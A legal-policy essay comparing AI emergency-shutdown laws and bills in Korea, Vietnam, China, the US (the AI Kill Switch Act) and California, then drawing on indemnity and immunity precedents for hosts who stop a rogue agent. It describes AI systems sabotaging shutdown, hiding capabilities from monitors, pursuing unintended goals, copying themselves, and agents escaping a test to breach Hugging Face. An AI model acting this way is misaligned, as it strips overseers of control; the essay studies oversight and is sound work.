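Article 60 of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization comes closer to an emergency power. The head of any central government agency can ask anyone who develops or uses AI, or provides an AI-based service, to activate an "emergency shutdown" if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The agency doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule.

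Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because every central agency has it and no dedicated body is responsible for using it. The power is also weak because the science minister can only recommend that companies build in a shutdown function. A company might therefore receive a request it cannot carry out, which could well be good cause for not complying.

The wording suits the takeover variant because an agency could send the request to both companies without deciding which one owned the agent. It doesn't help when the developer and user are unknown. An agency might argue that a cloud company selling AI services is a provider, but that argument is harder to make about a company that rents out an empty server.

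Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, adds only a power to make a company end a violation, after an investigation.

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence has been in force since 1 March 2026. Under Article 12, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. The responsible state agency can also require a temporary suspension or recall "when necessary", without first giving the company a chance to act.

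In the government's unofficial English translation, the sentence that gives the agency this power doesn't name who must obey. A Vietnamese official could therefore argue that the agency can require a host to suspend an agent with no known developer. But the article gives duties only to developers, providers, deployers and users, so the host would probably have the stronger argument unless it also used the agent.

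A temporary rule in Article 35 lets the authorities suspend older systems that pose a risk of serious harm, even if there has been no incident. The rule applies only while those systems have extra time to comply with the new law. That period ends in March 2027 for most systems and in September 2027 for those in healthcare, education and finance.

### China: blocking the service

Two sets of Chinese rules provide for limiting or suspending AI services, but both depend on a known provider. The 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. The rules on human-like chatbots, in force since July 2026, require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop its service and keep the records.

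If an AI service from outside mainland China violates China's 2023 rules, the national internet regulator notifies other government bodies, which use "technical measures and other necessary measures" against it. Chinese officials can therefore block the service without finding or persuading whoever runs it.

China also prepares for AI accidents through its general emergency management system. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 includes AI among the risks that officials must monitor, and its Cybersecurity Law lets authorities, with the central government's approval, restrict communications in a particular area during a major security incident. These powers act on the network, so authorities can use them without finding the AI's controller. They are also very blunt, and the government could use them to cut off a city's network to stop a protest as well as an AI agent. Perez notes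 that China built its AI rules on its practice of stopping services to control information.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would give emergency powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

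The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company only if the company operates the system or a product that includes it, offers it to others through an online service, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

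Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to:

- stop a model from producing output;
- end users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk;
- shut the system down completely.

The Secretary would also have to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version.

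An emergency order requires a "covered incident". There are four kinds, and none of them counts if it happens in structured testing:

1. The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
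4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Perez criticises the bill for letting officials act only after an incident is complete. This criticism is strongest for the second kind of incident, in which people have already died. The other three can happen before anyone is hurt, and the fourth is broad enough to cover much ordinary misbehaviour. The bill gives examples, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights, but doesn't limit the definition to them.

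The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before the order goes to the company. The order must be proportionate to the incident. According to the Turkish news agency Anadolu, the company carries out the order and the department gets no direct access to its servers. The company must act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating data, tell users, where possible, how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks compliance, inspecting the site if necessary.

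Of the American proposals that Perez compares, only this one requires the company to preserve the weights.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is considered refused. The company can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. Both penalties require notice and the chance of a hearing.

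Anthropic would have been better off under this procedure than under the June directive, which set no deadline for an answer and was issued under a statute that rules out ordinary court review. The bill doesn't rule out that review. But an order under the bill has no expiry date, and the bill doesn't describe what a company must do to get its model back online. It also gives only the company the right to challenge an order, so a customer such as Legion would have to find another basis for suing.

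### Who falls outside the bill

The renter in the test case is not a covered entity, because he doesn't sell a product that earns $500 million a year. The bill authorizes emergency orders only to "the covered entity at issue", so the host can't be ordered to act unless it operates the AI model itself. The bill also doesn't cover a dissolved company, or one with a few dozen staff that adapts another firm's model.

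If the agent uses a large company's model over the internet, the bill could still reach the agent through that company. The company would have to be able to suspend an account the Secretary identifies, but it would have to suspend the account only under an emergency order. It is also unclear whether the attack on the hospitals would be a covered incident, because the renter intended the attack and the model's developer did not. The bill refers to what "a developer or operator" intended without explaining whose intent matters when their intentions differ.

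If the agent runs on a model whose developer has published the weights, the supplier cannot switch it off. The bill reflects this difference only by directing the Secretary, when updating the definitions, to consider how companies release their weights.

New models may also fall outside the bill. Read literally, it requires the company to have earned the $500 million from that system in the previous calendar year, and a model released in June earned nothing the year before. The department could fix this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

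The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill exempts red-teaming (adversarial testing) but defines it as happening in a controlled environment, so supporters could argue that the exemption doesn't apply because the agents had escaped from theirs. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it, and an unreleased model has no outside customers. This gap is large because some of the most capable systems spend months inside a laboratory before release.

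### Congress in November 2026

On 26 November H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November, and he wants the bill passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

A second bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), covers oversight of advanced AI more generally. The version that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan, a Democrat, published an outline that would let states keep stricter rules, but a week later she had not published new bill text. Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, and says he would reject a federal standard that prevents states from going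 further.

The FRONTIER Act's original list of subjects that states can't regulate doesn't include orders to stop a model. A state might therefore be able to keep a shutdown power but lose the audits and incident reports officials would need to decide when to use it.

The executive branch has not filled the gap. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September recommends controls and audits but does not provide for halting a system.

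### California's recommendations

California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Perez notes that the law doesn't specify what officials should do with a report.

On 18 November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations from a panel of four experts he had convened that autumn. According to *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), Random Lengths News' reprint of the announcement, the main proposals would have the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to develop more advanced AI.

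The panel gives the developer first responsibility for containing a dangerous system. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would step in when a company refuses to act. The Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan* reports that the state could also step in when a company is unable to act, and that an order would remain in force during a court challenge. Developers would prepare containment plans with their cloud providers, covering training runs and autonomous agents as well as public access. Independent experts would test the plans regularly, partly to check that a model cannot resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers.

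Working with cloud providers in advance improves on H.R. 9917, because someone at the host would know the plan before an emergency. But the plans cover only a developer's own providers. *Al Bayan* reports that the panel acknowledged how hard it is to disable a model already running on independent servers, as the agent attacking the hospitals is.

An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, addressed hosts more directly. It would have required developers and some operators of large computing clusters to be able to carry out a full shutdown. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

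The new recommendations are not law. State legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he intends to work with them on legislation, according to *Al Bayan*.

### A British amendment aimed at data centres

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would bring large data centres under the country's cyber security rules and let ministers give regulated firms directions on national security grounds. The government rejected an amendment that would have added emergency powers over data centres and a right to challenge the use of those powers in the High Court.

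A power over data centres, like Perez's proposed order to hosts, would not depend on finding the controller. The right to go to the High Court would mainly help the data centre and perhaps its other customers.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier, October 2026) describes it as "dangerously unclear" who could use the proposed kill switches, what they would shut off, and when using them would be justified. H.R. 9917 specifies all three on paper. It would let the Secretary order a shutdown of a company's system when there is a covered incident. These may not be good rules, because the Secretary is a political appointee who would also decide whether an incident had occurred, using a definition that covers any unintended goal.

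Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion and is more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to do only what the rules require and stop competing on safety.

His point about speed is convincing for an attack that ends within hours. Officials would have to learn about the incident, decide that it met the definition and consult two other senior officials before sending the order. The company has 15 days to report an incident, so its report could easily arrive after the danger had passed.

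The new power could also be misused. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for public criticism, and the bill would give another department in the same administration a new power over the same company. Requiring a finding by technical experts outside the department would make it harder for the department to invent an incident.

Thierer's argument about competition is weaker. OpenAI had strong reasons to stop its agents after the Hugging Face intrusion, but it still took nine days to find the last version in use. Despite competition, the company had no reliable way to shut everything down. The bill would at least require companies to have one.

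Reason's article also reports concerns that the bill was a hasty reaction to that one intrusion, but the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done.

Supporters of the bill argue that officials will act in an emergency anyway, using whatever law they can find. Lieu said that the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law against Anthropic's models, according to the BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). The BBC also notes that companies have no duty to maintain a way to shut down their systems. The bill's supporters include ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, two groups that campaign for stronger AI rules.

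The best argument for some kind of legislation is that a law with a defined trigger and a five-day deadline for an answer is easier to challenge than an unpublished letter. The trigger in H.R. 9917 may be the wrong one, though, and officials could still use their existing powers when the new power's conditions are inconvenient. Congress could prevent that by making the new procedure the only one for emergency orders against AI systems, but H.R. 9917 doesn't.

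### Four limits on emergency powers

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more concerned about governors. Many state emergency laws cover any "man-made" disaster and let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement or take over private property. Cato worries that public fear of AI will make officials declare emergencies before one exists, and it wants legislatures to set limits now:

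- **An objective trigger.** A governor would need verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. A company's own warning or public anxiety would not be enough.
- **Approval by the legislature.** A declaration would lapse unless legislators ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days.
- **A fixed duration.** Each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence.
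- **A restricted set of tools.** The law would list which emergency powers apply to AI, and exclude the most sweeping, such as taking over property.

Cato's evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Both changes came after governors had used the powers and opinions had divided along party lines.

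Cato responds to the objection about speed by arguing that none of the limits prevents a governor from acting in the first hours. That is true of the second and third limits. Fourteen days is far longer than anyone needs to disconnect a server, and a stop that lasts for months should have a legislature's support.

The first limit could cause delay, because an independent body may need days to study an unfamiliar model. The delay would be shorter if the body only had to confirm what is happening to the victims. An expert on call could confirm an attack from the hospitals' logs within the hour, without knowing how the agent works. California's proposal leaves room for such a rule, since the independent experts who test shutdown plans could also confirm attacks.

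The last limit is a drawback when the controller is unknown, because taking over a data centre during a declared disaster is one of the few state powers that doesn't depend on finding the person who runs the agent. If legislators remove that power, they should replace it with something narrower, such as Perez's short-term order to hosts.

### The order and the empty address

The laws and bills give different answers when officials cannot send an order to an undisputed controller.

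| Law or bill | Controller unknown | Two companies claim the system | No controller left |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Nobody to order, though regulators may block a website offering the system | Whichever company counts as provider or deployer | Any remaining customer or distributor |
| Korea, Article 60 | Nobody to ask | Both companies | Any remaining user |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | Possibly the host | Either company | Possibly the host |
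| China's 2023 rules | Network blocking, if the service is foreign | Whichever company provides the service | Network blocking, if the service is foreign |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Only a large company supplying the model | The company operating the system, if it is large enough | Only a large company supplying the model |
| California's recommendations | Probably only the model's developer | Unsettled until there is a bill | Probably only the model's developer |

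The company that supplies the model may be the most useful one for the hospitals to contact. The host could identify it from the server's outgoing connections. If the supplier offers its model as an online service, it can cancel the account within minutes, and it would probably do so after a telephone call because its terms forbid such attacks. H.R. 9917 would ensure that it had the technical means. Cancelling the account would also stop any copy abroad that used the same login, which an order to the American host could not do. The agent could continue only if it had another account or its own model.

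In the takeover variant, the developer probably runs other products on the same account, so the supplier should suspend only the agent's access if it can distinguish the agent from those products.

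## Legal cover after the fact

No current law or bill on AI shutdowns would let a hospital's engineer break into the rented server in the test case. People who intervene anyway can seek four kinds of legal protection, which differ in who grants them and how soon the person knows about them.

| Protection | Who grants it | When the person knows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence of necessity | A court | After a lawsuit or charge | Whether anyone pays the owner |
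| Official immunity | Courts and the legislature | Mostly beforehand | Often, whether the act was lawful |
| Retroactive immunity | The legislature | Months or years later, if ever | Whom injured people can still sue |
| Advance protection for private defenders | The legislature | Before acting | Any act the statute doesn't list |

### The telephone companies

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international calls and emails without a warrant. The New York Times revealed this in December 2005 and reported that telephone companies had helped. Customers filed dozens of suits, including one in which Tash Hepting and other AT&T customers alleged that the company had given the NSA direct access to nearly all the traffic passing through its American facilities.

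The companies faced very large claims, because the federal Wiretap Act lets a court award $10,000 or more to each victim of illegal interception. In 2006 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case against AT&T.

Congress ended the suits with the FISA Amendments Act of 2008. Under section 802, a court must dismiss a civil suit against anyone accused of helping an intelligence agency if the Attorney General certifies one of five things:

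1. The special court that oversees intelligence surveillance had ordered the help.
2. The government had requested it in writing under one of two existing surveillance laws.
3. The government had directed it under certain other surveillance powers.
4. The help was part of a programme against terrorist attacks that the President authorised between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007, and the company had a written request saying that the President had authorised the activity and that officials had determined it was lawful.
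5. The company had not provided the alleged help.

The fourth ground made the immunity retroactive. A company had to show only that officials had said in writing that the surveillance was lawful, not that it was. A company that had helped after only a telephone call could not have used this ground.

The judge must accept the certificate if substantial evidence supports it, which is a lenient test. If the Attorney General declares that disclosure would harm national security, the judge reviews the certificate in private and cannot reveal which ground it relies on. Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed a public certificate and a classified one, and stated publicly only that each claim fell under at least one of the five grounds. The customers therefore never learned whether their company had obeyed a court order, helped without one or done nothing. The trial judge dismissed the suits in 2009.

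### Why the Ninth Circuit upheld the immunity

Thirty-three of the suits went together to a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit. In *Hepting v. AT&T Corp* (2011), the court considered only whether section 802 was constitutional, because the customers did not appeal the finding that enough evidence supported the certificates.

The customers argued that the Attorney General could now cancel surveillance law case by case, much as the President could cancel individual spending items under a 1996 statute that the Supreme Court later struck down. The judges answered that the surveillance laws remained in force and that Mukasey had merely triggered a defence Congress had written. Officials regularly trigger such defences, for example when they grant immunity to a witness who has to testify.

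The customers also objected that Congress had not told the Attorney General when to use the power. The court thought the five grounds limited him enough. It noted that the Supreme Court had struck down only two statutes for giving officials too little guidance, the last 75 years earlier, and that Congress has more freedom to delegate in matters of national security.

The court rejected the complaint that judicial review under section 802 was meaningless, because judges routinely apply the same standard to agency decisions. It also said that Mukasey's public support for the immunity did not matter, since he was certifying facts and did not decide the case. The customers knew the five possible grounds and had been able to submit hundreds of pages of evidence against them.

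The court also relied on the fact that Congress had protected only those who helped the government. The customers could still sue the government itself, and some were already doing so in *Jewel v. NSA*. The judges acknowledged that a law closing every court to a plausible constitutional claim would raise a serious question.

The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Hepting's case in October 2012. Another group of customers had argued that Congress had taken their property by ending their claims. The Ninth Circuit disposed of that challenge for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether there had been a taking, according to Justia's *McMurray, et al. v. Verizon Communications Inc., et al* (2011).

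### What happened to the suit against the government

The trial judge had dismissed *Jewel* in January 2010 because the plaintiffs could not show that the surveillance affected them personally. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the Ninth Circuit revived the suit on 29 December 2011, the same day it upheld the companies' immunity. The plaintiffs then spent another decade trying to prove that the NSA had intercepted their data.

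The plaintiffs lost because the government claimed that AT&T's and Verizon's participation was a state secret. An appeals panel upheld the dismissal in August 2021, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 13 June 2022, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Jewel v. National Security Agency* (2022). EFF, the digital rights group that represented the plaintiffs, complained that the courts had treated a widely known fact as a secret. The suit ended after almost 14 years without a ruling on whether the surveillance was lawful.

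This undermines the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. The right to sue the government was much weaker than it seemed in 2011, and the companies that held the relevant records were already immune from suit. Anyone designing a similar immunity for hosts that stop AI agents would need to check that plaintiffs can win against the remaining defendant.

One reason Congress protected the companies was the Senate Intelligence Committee's fear that firms would refuse lawful requests in future if helping led to years of litigation. Recent experience suggests that a clear order beforehand can also do much to keep companies cooperating. Section 702, the part of the 2008 Act that allows surveillance of foreigners abroad, expired in June 2026, but existing court orders let collection continue until March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton,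 the Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not caused a substantial decline in collection. He still wanted a quick renewal so that companies would not start refusing.

### Captain Little and his orders

American courts once gave much less weight to an official's instructions. In 1799, during an undeclared naval war with France, Congress allowed the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. The navy also instructed its captains to stop ships sailing from those ports. Captain George Little captured the *Flying Fish*, a Danish ship, as it left a French port in the Caribbean because he suspected that it was an American ship with Danish papers.

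Chief Justice John Marshall admitted in *Little v. Barreme* (1804) that he had first thought the orders should excuse Little from paying damages, but the other justices changed his mind. He wrote that the instructions "cannot change the nature of the transaction" and that without them the seizure was a plain trespass. Little had to pay the owner, even though Marshall thought the navy's version of the law would have worked better than the one Congress passed.

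Congress eventually reimbursed Little. *Public Wrongs and Private Bills* (Pfander and Hunt, 2010) explains that officers of the period could ask Congress for a private bill, a law for one person's benefit, to repay damages they owed for acts in the line of duty. A court could then rule on the legality of an act without ruining the officer, and the injured owner received compensation. But the officer had to trust Congress to pass the bill, and an engineer deciding whether to disconnect a server would probably want firmer protection.

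### Acts of indemnity

In 1861 President Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right of a prisoner to have a judge examine the detention, without first asking Congress. The army arrested thousands of civilians. In March 1863, Congress passed the Habeas Corpus Suspension Act, which authorised further suspensions. Under the Act, anyone sued or prosecuted over an arrest or search made during the rebellion could use as a defence an order from the President or under his authority. Defendants could move such cases from state to federal courts, and plaintiffs had two years to sue. To protect some prisoners, the Act also required officials to give judges lists of their names.

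The Act still allowed some suits, but it could reduce the damages to almost nothing. A military commission in Indiana sentenced Lambdin Milligan, a lawyer, to death in 1864, and the Supreme Court ruled two years later that the commission had no power to try him. Milligan sued the officers responsible, and in 1871 a jury awarded him five dollars, partly because the two-year limit excluded most of his imprisonment.

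Britain's Parliament has passed many acts of indemnity. The constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey called them "the legalisation of illegality" in *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885), but he thought them consistent with the rule of law because an official who broke the law in a crisis remained liable until Parliament chose to intervene. Parliament could limit its protection to people who had acted in good faith, which would exclude an official who used the crisis to settle a private grudge.

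Courts sometimes enforced such limits. During the Irish rebellion of 1798, the High Sheriff of Tipperary had a teacher named Wright flogged as a suspected rebel. The Irish Parliament had passed an indemnity act, but a judge told the jury that it did not protect a magistrate who had punished someone without a proper inquiry. The jury awarded Wright £500. The same condition would make sense for indemnity covering interventions on AI systems, because a host can check a server's traffic in a few minutes before disconnecting it.

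### Burmah Oil and the War Damage Act

A legislature can also use a retroactive law to take away compensation for a lawful act. In March 1942 British forces destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations near Rangoon the day before the Japanese army arrived. Everyone accepted that this was lawful, but the company argued that the public should pay for property the Crown had destroyed for the public's benefit.

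In 1964 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by three votes to two that the Crown owed Burmah Oil compensation for deliberately destroying its property. The judges distinguished this from damage in battle, for which nobody owes compensation. Parliament responded with the War Damage Act 1965, which removed any common law right to compensation for property the Crown lawfully damages or destroys in war. The Act also applied to past destruction and required courts to dismiss pending claims, so Burmah Oil received no compensation.

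The US Supreme Court had reached the same result as Parliament, without legislation, in *United States v. Caltex* (1952). The army had blown up oil depots in Manila before the Japanese entered the city, and paid for the fuel but not the installations. Seven of the nine justices held that the Constitution did not require it to pay for the installations. In both countries, the company that lost its property bore the cost of a decision that benefited the public. A cloud customer whose server the government lawfully disconnects could be in much the same position.

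### Necessity in domestic courts

On 24 December 1849, as a fire spread through San Francisco, the city's chief magistrate, John Geary, ordered a building destroyed to create a firebreak. The building would have burned anyway, but its owner, Pascal Surocco, was still removing his goods and sued for what he lost. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the California Supreme Court held that Geary owed nothing, because anyone may destroy property to stop a fire from spreading if doing so is clearly necessary.

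The court was uneasy about this result and suggested that the state legislature decide who could order such destruction and how to compensate owners. An AI statute could specify both.

People who act to protect their own property are in a weaker position. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a ship's crew kept the vessel tied to a dock during a storm, and it damaged the dock. Minnesota's highest court accepted that the crew had acted reasonably but made the shipowner pay $500. For emergencies in general, German civil law similarly requires owners to tolerate interference that is necessary to avert a much greater present danger, but lets them claim compensation. This seems fairer than *Surocco*, because it lets people act quickly without leaving a stranger to bear the loss.

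Necessity is a less certain defence to a criminal charge. The US Supreme Court wrote in 2001 that it was an open question whether federal courts could recognise the defence if a statute didn't provide for it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act doesn't provide for it. A hospital's engineer would also have trouble showing that breaking into the server was necessary if nobody had phoned the host.

### Official immunity

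Police officers and federal agents have much stronger protection. Under the doctrine of qualified immunity, an official sued for violating someone's constitutional rights owes damages only if the right was so clearly established that a reasonable official would have known about it. Few courts have considered cases in which officials disabled an AI agent, so the first officers to disable one by mistake would probably be immune.

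A judge can also find that the right was not clearly established without deciding whether the officer violated it, so the next officer still doesn't know whether the same conduct is legal. Pfander and Hunt contrast this with the early republic, when courts ruled on legality and left Congress to decide who should bear the cost.

When a federal employee is sued for an ordinary wrong such as negligence, the Attorney General can certify that the employee was acting within the scope of the job. The United States then replaces the employee as defendant. The Ninth Circuit cited this procedure as a precedent for the telephone companies' certificates. However, the United States has not consented to be sued over many decisions that involve policy judgment, which might include a decision to disconnect a server on incomplete evidence.

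English police have no general immunity of this kind. A chief constable is liable for officers' wrongful acts in the course of their duties and pays from public funds, so victims know whom to sue and the defendant can afford to compensate them.

Private firms can rarely use official immunity. In *Wyatt v. Cole* (1992), the US Supreme Court refused qualified immunity to private people who had used a state law, later found unconstitutional, to have someone's property seized. A host that disconnects a server because a police officer phoned may therefore have less legal protection than the officer.

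### Advance protection for private defenders

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects some private defenders before they act. It lets companies monitor their own systems and share information about threats with the government and each other. Nobody can sue them for this if they follow the Act's rules, such as removing personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat. A hospital could send its logs to the host under the Act.

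The Act also lets a company take defensive measures on its own systems, or on somebody else's with written consent. This permission excludes measures that destroy or substantially harm a system whose owner has not agreed. The clause protecting companies from lawsuits covers monitoring and sharing but does not mention defensive measures. The Act therefore does not protect an engineer who deletes an agent from a rented server.

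The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, a bill first introduced in Congress in 2017 but never passed, would have gone further. It would have given companies a defence to prosecution if they told the FBI and then entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or disrupt the attack. It would not have blocked civil suits or allowed companies to destroy other people's data. The Hugging Face intrusion illustrates a danger of such a law. The agents were working through machines that belonged to other victims, so a company striking back could have entered those victims' computers.

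Even the 2015 Act's limited protection now depends on short extensions. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Act runs until 11 December 2026, and that 35 business associations want Congress to keep a clause in the House's defence bill that would extend it through 2035. The law lapsed during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, will not accept a long renewal without a provision on free speech (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)).

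If the Act lapses again, it will still protect earlier sharing that followed its rules. But a hospital's lawyers would have to check whether it was in force at the time of an attack, much as officials have had to do with the power to stop drones.

### Gross's case for breaking the law openly

Oren Gross, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) that officials facing a grave emergency should sometimes break the law and admit it. He worried that if judges stretch a rule to approve an emergency measure, officials can use the stretched version after the emergency for less serious problems.

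Gross would leave the rule unchanged. An official who thinks the danger requires breaking it should do so publicly, explain why and accept the consequences. The public then decides, through legislators, juries or elections, whether to punish the official or ratify the act. The official can't know the public's decision in advance, which should discourage breaking the law for a minor reason.

President Jefferson did something similar in 1807. After a British warship attacked the American frigate *Chesapeake*, he ordered military supplies without money from Congress. When Congress met, he told it what he had done, and it approved the spending.

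The main objection to legalizing officials' actions afterward is that they learn to expect it. Between 1727 and 1828, Parliament passed an indemnity act almost every year for Protestants outside the Church of England who had taken public office without the religious test the law required. The acts were humane, but people could plan on the next one, so the ban stayed on the books but lost much of its force. An official who could count on a similar act after every emergency would have little reason to hesitate before breaking the law.

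David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, prefers emergency powers that legislatures and courts design and supervise. Such powers can spread into ordinary use, as Gross pointed out, but judges can at least enforce the text of a statute.

The telephone companies' immunity does not fit Gross's model well. The government kept the surveillance secret until a newspaper revealed it. Congress then debated the immunity in public and granted it, but neither Congress nor the public could openly name the companies, so voters could not judge what each one had done.

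Gross's model works better for a president making a rare decision than for companies dealing with AI agents. A host that disconnects dangerous servers every week cannot ask the legislature to ratify each case. Explaining the act publicly is also riskier for a private engineer, because the explanation could be used as a confession in a criminal case. A small hosting company might never get a hearing, though Jefferson could count on one in Congress.

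### If someone stops the wrong server

Suppose the server attacking the hospitals turns out to belong to another victim and was also running a clinic's patient monitoring.

If an engineer at the hosting company suspended the AI system, a criminal charge would be very unlikely, because the company is entitled to control its own machines. The customer could probably recover little under its contract. Other businesses that lost only money would also struggle to recover damages, because American negligence law generally does not compensate strangers for purely financial losses.

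A patient harmed when an alarm failed would have a much better claim. The court would ask whether the engineer had compared the hospitals' logs with the server's traffic and checked what else the server was running. The host would normally have to pay for its employee's carelessness, though the patient could sue the engineer too. A warrant or court order would strengthen the host's defence considerably. A written request from the police would help less, but it would prove what they asked for, and a later immunity law might require one, as section 802 did.

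A hospital engineer who broke in and deleted the agent would be much more exposed to liability. The 2015 Act would not apply, official immunity would be unavailable, and the necessity defence would be doubtful while the host could still be reached by telephone. Even if a court accepted that the hospital had acted reasonably, *Vincent* suggests that it would have to pay for the damage, because it was protecting its own patients and records.

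Police officers would probably pay nothing themselves. The clinic might sue the government for taking its property without compensation, but the Fifth Circuit rejected a similar claim in *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2023). Like the clinic, Vicki Baker had done nothing wrong, but police in Texas badly damaged her house while pursuing an armed fugitive who had taken a girl hostage. The court held that the federal Constitution did not require compensation because the damage was necessary to prevent imminent harm, though it left open a claim under Texas law.

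In the takeover variant, if the host had kept a copy of the agent, the rightful owner could claim compensation for the lost time at most.

Congress could pass an immunity law after a serious incident, more likely for a company that had stopped a famous attack than for one that had disconnected a clinic. The telephone companies that received immunity were large, they had acted at the President's request, and a Senate committee thought the country needed their help again. A small host would have none of these advantages. An American immunity law also would not protect it abroad, and neither would an American warrant.

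A compensation fund would deal with the problem more directly. If a statute authorised hosts to suspend a server on specified evidence and paid innocent customers from public money, the engineer could decide quickly and the clinic would not have to prove that anyone had been careless. The fund should pay less, or recover its money from the host, if the host skipped the basic checks, because hosts would otherwise have little reason to do them.
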